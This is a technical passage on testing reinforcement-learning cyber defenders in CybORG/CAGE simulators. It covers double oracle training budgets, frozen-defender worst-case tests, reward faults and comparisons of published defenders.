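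Their general rule for choosing a starting point balances reuse against exploration. With probability $\epsilon$, a run explores by starting either from random weights or from a policy chosen in advance, such as a generalist. Otherwise it starts from an old policy drawn from that side's current mixture. The probability $\epsilon$ is 1 in the first round and shrinks by a constant factor after each round. With a factor of 0.9, for example, the chance of exploring is 39% in round 10 and 14% in round 20.

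This schedule explores least often near the end of the loop, when exploration matters most for deciding whether to stop. In CAGE 2, the short runs from old policies missed a damaging attack that a longer run from random weights then found. Even an exploratory run can miss such an attack if it starts from a generalist.

CAGE 4 gave a more favourable result. The equilibrium loss was 408.67 points after the first round and 412.7 after five rounds of 2.5-million-step runs. Palmer and colleagues then gave the attackers 5 million steps. Both the shaped and the unshaped attacker stopped improving after about 2 million steps and did less damage than the existing attacker mixture. The final estimate was 411.91. The longer runs don't seem to have found anything the shorter ones missed, although both may have missed the same things.

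A sensible compromise is to use short runs for most of the loop and full runs from random weights at the end. With one method per side, 20 rounds at 1.5 million steps and three at 5 million take 90 million training steps, compared with 230 million for 23 full rounds. If one of the final runs finds a large improvement, the loop has to continue, so the analyst should keep some training steps in reserve. Reward shaping with old value functions can also make short runs more productive.

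Stopping the double oracle loop early saves both training and simulation. Later rounds need the most simulation to fill in the payoff table, because each new policy has more opponents to play. But a small measured gap is a weak reason to stop, since it may only mean that the learners failed to find better policies. If the budget runs out, the analyst can still report the best mixture found so far and the strongest attack found against it.

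### Faster simulators

A faster simulator lowers both terms without reducing the number of steps. CybORG++ includes MiniCAGE, a lightweight reimplementation of CAGE 2. Lanier and colleagues cite a speed-up of up to 1,000 times when many copies run in parallel. They say the developers built MiniCAGE because large-scale evaluation was infeasible in the original simulator.

The whole analysis won't become a thousand times faster, because training also has to update the networks. If simulation takes 80% of training time and updates take 20%, even an infinitely fast simulator would make training only five times faster. A faster simulator helps more with filling the table, which requires no updates, but the policies still have to compute their actions.

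Faster simulators usually save time by leaving out detail about hosts, processes and network packets. Lanier and colleagues prefer to keep the detailed simulator and run it less often, because that detail may be the reason for doing the analysis. If an attack depends on something the fast simulator leaves out, more training in that simulator won't find it. A reimplementation can also differ from the original by accident, for example by processing the two sides' actions in a different order.

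An analyst could train policies in the fast simulator and fill the payoff table in the detailed one. The policies' scores would then be realistic, but training could still miss attacks that work only in the detailed simulator. Estimating the payoffs can also take longer than training. If a step in the detailed simulator takes 100 times as long as a training step in the fast one, the 1.21 million steps for the smaller table take as long as 121 million training steps, which is more than all the training in that example.

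Both simulators take more computation to run on larger networks. Lanier and Vorobeychik note that double oracle's computation grows faster than linearly with network size, which is why MetaDOAR considers only a few devices at each step.

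## What the analysis shows about a defender's robustness

When the double oracle loop stops, the analyst has a defender mixture and a table of its losses to every attacker found. Most of those attackers were trained against earlier mixtures, so their results are weak evidence of how the final mixture would perform against an attacker trained to beat it. The final defender therefore needs a separate test, which also works for defenders trained by other methods.

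### A test for a frozen defender

1. Freeze the defender. This fixes the network weights, any hand-written rules around them, and the way the policy turns probabilities into actions. For a mixture, it also fixes the probabilities and the moment of the draw.
2. Train new attackers against it from random weights. Use several learning methods, several seeds for each, and at least as many training steps as the attackers in the loop had.
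3. Play every attacker, old and new, against the frozen defender in fresh episodes, and score them with the original reward.
4. Report the largest average loss, and how far it exceeds the loss to the attacker mixture from the loop.
5. Play the defender against attackers that had no part in its training or in the choice of its settings.
6. Repeat the test on defenders trained from other seeds.

If $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the attackers in step 3, the two figures in step 4 are

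$$\hat{L} = \max_{i}\, \ell(\mu_B, r_i) \;\le\; L(\mu_B), \qquad \hat{E} = \hat{L} - \ell(\mu_B, \mu_R)$$

Apart from sampling error, the true worst-case loss is at least $\hat{L}$. Including the old attackers when taking the maximum prevents a negative exploitability like the −12.50 on Miles's poster.

The details in step 1 can matter a great deal. When Rice and colleagues ran the released KEEP defender in CAGE 4, it lost 187 points per episode if it sampled its actions from its probabilities and 552 if it always took the most probable action. The weights were identical in both cases, so a test report that identifies a defender only by its weights is incomplete.

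An intruder needs only one attack that works, so the analyst takes the maximum over attacker seeds. For defender seeds, the analyst should show the whole spread, because an organisation that retrains a defender gets only one of many possible results. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three seeds after repairing some faults in its training code, and the average losses ranged from 190 to 317 points. The released version loses about 191, near the low end of that range, so a good result for that version is not evidence that the method reliably produces good defenders.

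### The test applied to a small CybORG network

McDonald (2023) carried out much of this test in a master's thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. The network has two subnets and five machines that the defender can restore. Each episode lasts 12 steps, and the attacker cannot disrupt the operational server before step 8. The reward follows CAGE 2, and the game is zero-sum.

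The thesis uses fictitious play, which gives all the earlier opponents equal weight in training. After 100 generations, McDonald played every defender against every attacker in the pool for 50 games and chose the defender with the smallest worst-case loss, 5.39 points. He then froze it and trained four new attackers against it. The best of them inflicted 5.36 points, so the pool had given a good estimate of what a new PPO attacker could do. (The thesis describes the new figure as 0.03 worse for the defender, but it is 0.03 better.)

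He also chose the best attacker from a separate run and trained new defenders against it. The table shows the defender's average loss over 1,000 games for each pairing.

| | Attacker from the pool | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender from the pool | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| New defender | 4.02 | 4.98 |

When the two policies from the pools play each other, the attacker can gain 0.59 points by switching to the new attacker, and the defender can gain 0.77 by switching to the new defender. The measured equilibrium gap is the sum of these gains, 1.36 points, which is more than a quarter of the defender's loss. McDonald nevertheless concludes that both policies are close to optimal, and expects the two sides to guarantee different scores.

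By the minimax theorem, however, those guarantees are equal if both sides can use mixtures. The gap may exist because training stopped short of the best policies. It may also exist because these policies act only on the current observation vector, with no memory of earlier ones, and a single policy of that kind may be unable to match the best mixture. If the new policies are close to best responses, the best possible defence loses between 4.02 and 5.38 points, and the chosen defender loses at most 1.36 points more.

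The new attackers used the same PPO settings as those in the pool, so their failure to do more damage shows only that the pool was varied enough to represent attackers trained with those settings.

### Deploying the mixture or one of its policies

McDonald's game also shows why a predictable defender is easy to exploit. Suppose the attacker has just gained user access to the operational server. Both sides choose their next action at the same time, and the simulator carries out the defender's first.

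If the attacker always tries to escalate its access, the defender can restore the server, and the escalation fails. But if the defender always restores, the attacker can stop escalating and exploit the server again on every step. Each new exploit lands just after a Restore, and the defender loses a point each time. If the defender then stops restoring, the attacker can escalate and again threaten a 10-point Impact. Early policies in the thesis cycled through these responses, while later ones chose between them at random.

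These later policies randomise during the episode, whereas a double oracle mixture randomises once, at the start. But Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player remembers everything it has seen and done, any mixture has an equivalent single policy that randomises its actions. An analyst could therefore train one network to imitate the whole mixture, but the imitation would introduce its own errors and need a new test.

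Each policy in the defender's mixture was trained against a fixed mixture of opponents. A defender with memory gains nothing by being unpredictable against a fixed opponent, so training can settle on a nearly deterministic policy. The attacker is then uncertain only about which policy was drawn at the start. The new attackers in the thesis show the same effect. They trained against one frozen defender and settled on a single action in almost every situation.

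In the three-by-three worked example, the final mixture loses 4.05 points in the worst case. Deploying one of its policies is worse:

| Policy | Probability in the mixture | Worst-case loss if deployed alone |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.55 | 6 |
| D2 | 0.35 | 7 |
| D3 | 0.10 | 5 |

D1 has the highest probability, but D3 is the safest to use alone. An organisation that can run only one policy should therefore run the full test on each candidate separately.

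If the attacker knows which policy is running before it attacks, the mixture's average loss is $0.55 \times 6 + 0.35 \times 7 + 0.10 \times 5 = 6.25$, which is worse than always using D3. An organisation that draws a policy once and runs it for a year has a similar problem, because an intruder who keeps coming back can learn how the policy behaves.

A real defender doesn't know when an intrusion begins, so it can't simply draw a new policy from the mixture for each one. It could draw one every night instead, but some draws would then fall in the middle of an attack, and the new policy would take over a partly compromised network when it may never have seen one like it. An analyst who plans to deploy a mixture this way should simulate the nightly draws too, because the payoff table covers only policies that play from start to finish.

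### Attackers from outside the loop

Testing against held-out attackers in step 5 can reveal weaknesses that the worst case misses. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested several CAGE 2 defenders, including the voting ensemble that finished second in the challenge, against an attack strategy they hadn't seen in training. The defenders did worse overall against this strategy, even though it was less efficient than the attackers they had trained against. A weak attacker can create situations that a skilled one avoids, and a learned defender may have no useful response to them. The held-out attackers should therefore include some weak and unusual ones.

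*PoolFlip* compares ways of preparing a defender for such attackers. Its game reduces the network to a single resource, such as a server, which the attacker and defender keep taking from each other. Neither side automatically sees the other's moves. A player loses 2 points for taking the resource and 1 for checking who holds it, and earns 1 point for each step it holds the resource, over 100 steps.

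The defenders trained with PPO against five scripted attackers. One baseline trained against the scripts one after another (iterated best response), and the others used PSRO with different mixtures of them. The table shows the defender's average reward, so higher is better.

| Training opponents | Against the five training attackers | Against seven new attackers | Worst result against a new attacker |
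|---|---|---|---|
| One script after another | 23.2 | 14.2 | −19.0 |
| All scripts equally | 25.8 | 27.2 | −11.0 |
| More weight on attackers that deny the defender 50% control | 31.1 | 32.3 | 4.2 |
| More weight on attackers that deny it 70% control | 27.4 | 20.1 | −12.4 |

Training against a mixture helped with unfamiliar attackers in all three cases, and the best version more than doubled the baseline's average. The rule was otherwise the same for the two control targets, but their results differed by 12 points against the unfamiliar attackers and by less than 4 against the training attackers. Testing only against the training attackers would therefore understate the difference.

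The seven new attackers are the training scripts with different timings. For example, one attacks every 8 steps instead of every 4, which gives the defender more time in control. The defenders did best when the new interval was a multiple of the old one. Nobody trained an attacker to beat these defenders, so the experiment measures only their tolerance of modest changes, and their worst-case loss remains unknown. The main experiments trained only the defender, against fixed attacker scripts, and so left out the attacker's half of the double oracle loop.

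### How much depends on the attacker's learner

The safest way to find a worst case is to calculate it. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) does this for a simpler kind of game. The defender decides in advance, within a budget, how much each security control will slow the attacker down. The attacker then tries controls one at a time, sees whether each attempt worked, and changes route whenever that helps. For a broad class of attack graphs, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for computing the attacker's exact best response.

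One of its examples shows how misleading a simpler attacker can be. An attacker that reaches the target after time $T$ scores $e^{-T}$. It can take a route that always works and takes 2.5 units of time. Or it can spend 1 unit breaking a first control, which opens 20 others. It can try each of these once, which takes 0.1 units and has a 10% chance of success, and it needs to break only one.

A simplified attacker treats the 20 options as separate routes, each of which requires breaking the first control again. All of them then look poor, so it takes the safe route and scores $e^{-2.5} = 0.082$. The best attacker breaks the first control once and then tries the options in turn, with an expected score of 0.177. Testing with only the simplified attacker would therefore give less than half of the true worst-case score. It would also lead the defender to strengthen the safe route, which the best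 attacker needs only if all 20 attempts fail, about 12% of the time.

Tan and colleagues cite work by Ling and colleagues showing that defences optimised against heuristic attackers can be far from optimal. The exact method doesn't extend to CybORG, where the defender watches and responds during the attack. But an analyst could run the learner from step 2 on a game like this one and measure how far it falls short of the known answer. If the learner misses the better attack here, there is little reason to trust it on a larger network.

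In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) froze two strong defenders, Cardiff University's winning CAGE 2 entry and a CAGE 2 version of KEEP, and trained PPO attackers against them. Some attackers learned from the ordinary CAGE 2 penalties. Others learned from a staged reward for each step of a plausible attack, such as breaking into the enterprise subnet and then reaching the operational server.

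They also gave some attackers new actions. One floods a machine with traffic to distract the defender. Another is a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the usual one. The table shows the share of time steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, never disrupted it.

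| Attacker's actions | Cardiff, CAGE 2 reward | Cardiff, staged reward | KEEP, CAGE 2 reward | KEEP, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Original and flooding | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Original and stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| All of these | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the Cardiff defender had already faced all of the attacker's actions. Changing only the attacker's training reward raised its success from 3% to 65% of steps. The ordinary reward already favoured the better attack, because it included the 10-point penalty for each disruption. The first attacker still failed to find that attack, so an analyst who tested the defender only against the first attacker would have called the defender robust.

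The staged reward has limits too. The best possible attacker can't do worse when it gains an action, because it can ignore the new one. Yet the attacker's success against Cardiff fell from 0.65 to 0.58 when flooding became available, so training didn't find the best attacker. One possible reason is that, under the staged reward, the attacker must flood at least three machines before it moves on, whether or not that helps.

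KEEP's zero in the first row therefore shows only that the trained attackers found no way to disrupt the server. Each attacker trained for 1.25 million steps, a quarter as long as Palmer and colleagues' full runs, and Potteiger and colleagues kept the best of four runs. An attacker can also do damage without disrupting the server. KEEP lost 42.1 points per episode to a learned attacker that had the original actions and never disrupted the server, compared with 14.9 to B-line and 16.8 to Meander.

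### New actions for the attacker

KEEP's results depend heavily on which actions the attacker can use. It prevented every disruption when the attacker had only the original actions, but the attacker succeeded on about 70% of steps once it could use the stealthy exploit, which the original simulator didn't include. A worst-case loss therefore applies only to the set of actions used to calculate it.

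Language-model attackers can write commands and adapt tools as they go, and in 2026 they completed a simulated network attack in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the simulators discussed here do not model this behaviour, because they limit an attacker to a short fixed list of actions.

A defender can learn to handle a new action once the simulator includes it. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against a mix of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. The learned attackers in this comparison also received information about which stage of the attack they had reached.

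| Attacker's actions | Loss to learned attacker, before | After | Loss to B-line, after | Loss to Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.1 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Original and flooding | 392.4 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 21.5 |
| Original and stealthy exploit | 757.5 | 55.2 | 24.9 | 21.7 |
| All of these | 894.1 | 39.7 | 21.2 | 18.8 |

The improvement is large, though the retrained defenders lose somewhat more to the two scripts, at most 10 points more to B-line and 5 more to Meander. But the retrained defenders faced the same learned attackers that they had trained against. The paper reports no new attacker trained against the retrained defenders, so the experiment covers one round of a process that could continue. The Cardiff defender also scored well against the scripts that it trained on, but those scores did not show how it would do against new attackers.

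### Faults in the score

All of these measurements depend on the simulator's reward being a sensible measure of harm. Rice and colleagues checked this for CAGE 4 by recording which actions each agent requested and which the simulator carried out. They found faults that would directly affect the values in a payoff table.

In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps, a Remove three and an attacker's exploit four. If an agent requests another action before the current one finishes, the simulator drops the request without an error. If the dropped request was a Restore, the defending team still loses one point. The reward tables in the challenge's documentation don't list this penalty, and the documented observation doesn't include whether the agent is busy.

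The two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have built-in checks for this. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its loss roughly doubled, rising by 146 points per episode, even though its agents carried out the same actions at every step. KEEP lost about 100 points more without its check. Even with the checks on, the Restore charge accounts for 41% of KEEP's loss to the standard attacker and about 40 of the 51 points that separate the two defenders.

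The earlier two-by-two game can show how this affects an equilibrium. Suppose Defender B keeps sending Restores to busy agents, which has no effect on the network but adds 25 points to Defender B's loss against either attacker.

| | Direct attacker | Sweeping attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 10 | 40 |
| Defender B, without the charge | 30 | 20 |
| Defender B, with the charge | 55 | 45 |

Defender A now looks better against both attackers, so the solver gives it all the probability. The attacker responds with the sweeping attack, and the defender loses 40 points. The original mixture of A and B would have lost only 25 points in real damage. In the next round, new defenders also train against the wrong attacker mixture, so the fault affects both which policies the loop finds and how it weights them.

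Running more simulations doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the averages more precise estimates of the wrong quantity. Bounds based on sampling error don't cover it either. A better safeguard is to store each part of the reward separately, so that the analyst can remove a doubtful part, solve the table again and see whether the equilibrium changes. Policies trained on the faulty reward would still need retraining.

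The number of episodes can also be misleading. When KEEP's copy of the evaluation script runs episodes in parallel with 12 workers, it visits at most 12 distinct scenarios, however many episodes the analyst requests. A standard error that treats 100 such episodes as independent would be too small. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that came from this parallel mode.

The dropped requests could also affect learned attackers. The standard scripted attacker waits for each action to finish, but an attacker that requests an action on every step would lose every request it made during an exploit and might learn incorrectly what those actions do. That could make the attacker weaker and the defender look more robust. Rice and colleagues infer this from the simulator's code and have not measured its effect.

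### Simulator rules and the attacker's goals

Even a reward that works as intended can reflect a rule that no real network has. The cycle of restoring and exploiting in McDonald's thesis depends on both sides acting in the same fixed time steps, with the defender always acting first. His attackers learned to exploit a server they already controlled in case the defender was about to restore it. His defenders could safely ignore an escalation on the last step, because the episode ended before it could matter.

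The thesis also reports that Remove worked much less often than intended, possibly because of changes McDonald made to the simulator. The defenders learned to avoid it on most machines. They never prioritised Analyse either, because the alerts they received without using it already gave them enough information. A defender trained in this simulator would therefore be a poor guide to how much investigation a real network needs.

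McDonald suggests using such behaviour to decide which parts of a simulator to improve first. An analyst interpreting a worst-case loss can similarly replay the most damaging attack and check whether each step would work outside the simulator. If the attack relies on a quirk of the simulator, the loss may overstate the danger. A quirk can also protect the defender by blocking an attack that would work in reality. This is harder to notice because there is no attack to replay.

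The worst-case loss is a maximum over every attacker policy, so it covers attackers who use the same actions but don't fit the zero-sum assumption. Real intruders want money, information or disruption, and few want to lower a defender's score as such. If the analyst could calculate the worst-case loss exactly, no attacker limited to those actions could push the defender's average loss above it, whatever their goal.

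That limit applies only to harms that the score counts. The CAGE 2 reward does not count user-level access, so an intruder could use that access to copy files quietly without lowering the defender's score. A defender could therefore have a low worst-case loss and still let this happen every time. To make the attacker more realistic, Potteiger and colleagues left the Restore penalty out of its reward, but the game is then no longer strictly zero-sum.

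The attacker's assumed goal also affects the choice of defender. A mixture that minimises the worst loss may give up some protection against more likely attackers to guard against one that nobody would use. An organisation that knows its probable intruders well could report its losses against them alongside the worst case.

### Comparing defenders under the same attack

A test can be useful even if it doesn't find the true worst case. Engineers compare locks by how long they resist a standard set of tools, which helps buyers even though better tools exist. Testers can compare two defenders in the same way, by running them in the same simulator against attackers with the same actions, learning methods and training budget.

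Some comparisons between defenders hold when the attacker changes. H-MARL Expert lost less than KEEP against both the standard CAGE 4 attacker and a version that Rice and colleagues rewrote to do about six times as much damage. In CAGE 2, an attacker trained with the staged reward and the original actions disrupted the server on 65% of steps against Cardiff but never against KEEP, so KEEP was clearly harder for that learner to beat. The stealthy exploit removed this difference, with success rates of 0.72 and 0.73 against the two defenders, so a report comparing them has to include which actions the attacker had.

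A shared learner doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may come closer to the best attack on one defender than on the other. If it falls short by $\delta_1$ against the first defender and $\delta_2$ against the second, the measured difference is

$$\hat{L}_1 - \hat{L}_2 = (L_1 - L_2) - (\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

Comparing two defenders by the attacks a learner finds gives the true difference between their worst-case losses only if the learner underestimates both losses by the same amount. Suppose the true worst-case losses are 60 and 50, and the learner finds attacks that cause losses of 35 and 45. The first defender then appears better by 10 points, although its true worst-case loss is 10 points higher. Repeating the comparison with a different kind of learner makes such a reversal easier to detect.

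The test is better at ruling out a bad defender than at certifying a good one. Anyone with the simulator can replay the attack on Cardiff's defender, but a defender that resists an attacker trained the same way may still have a weakness that the attacker couldn't find. Even so, the test is more informative than a score against B-line and Meander, since neither script disrupted the operational server against either defender.
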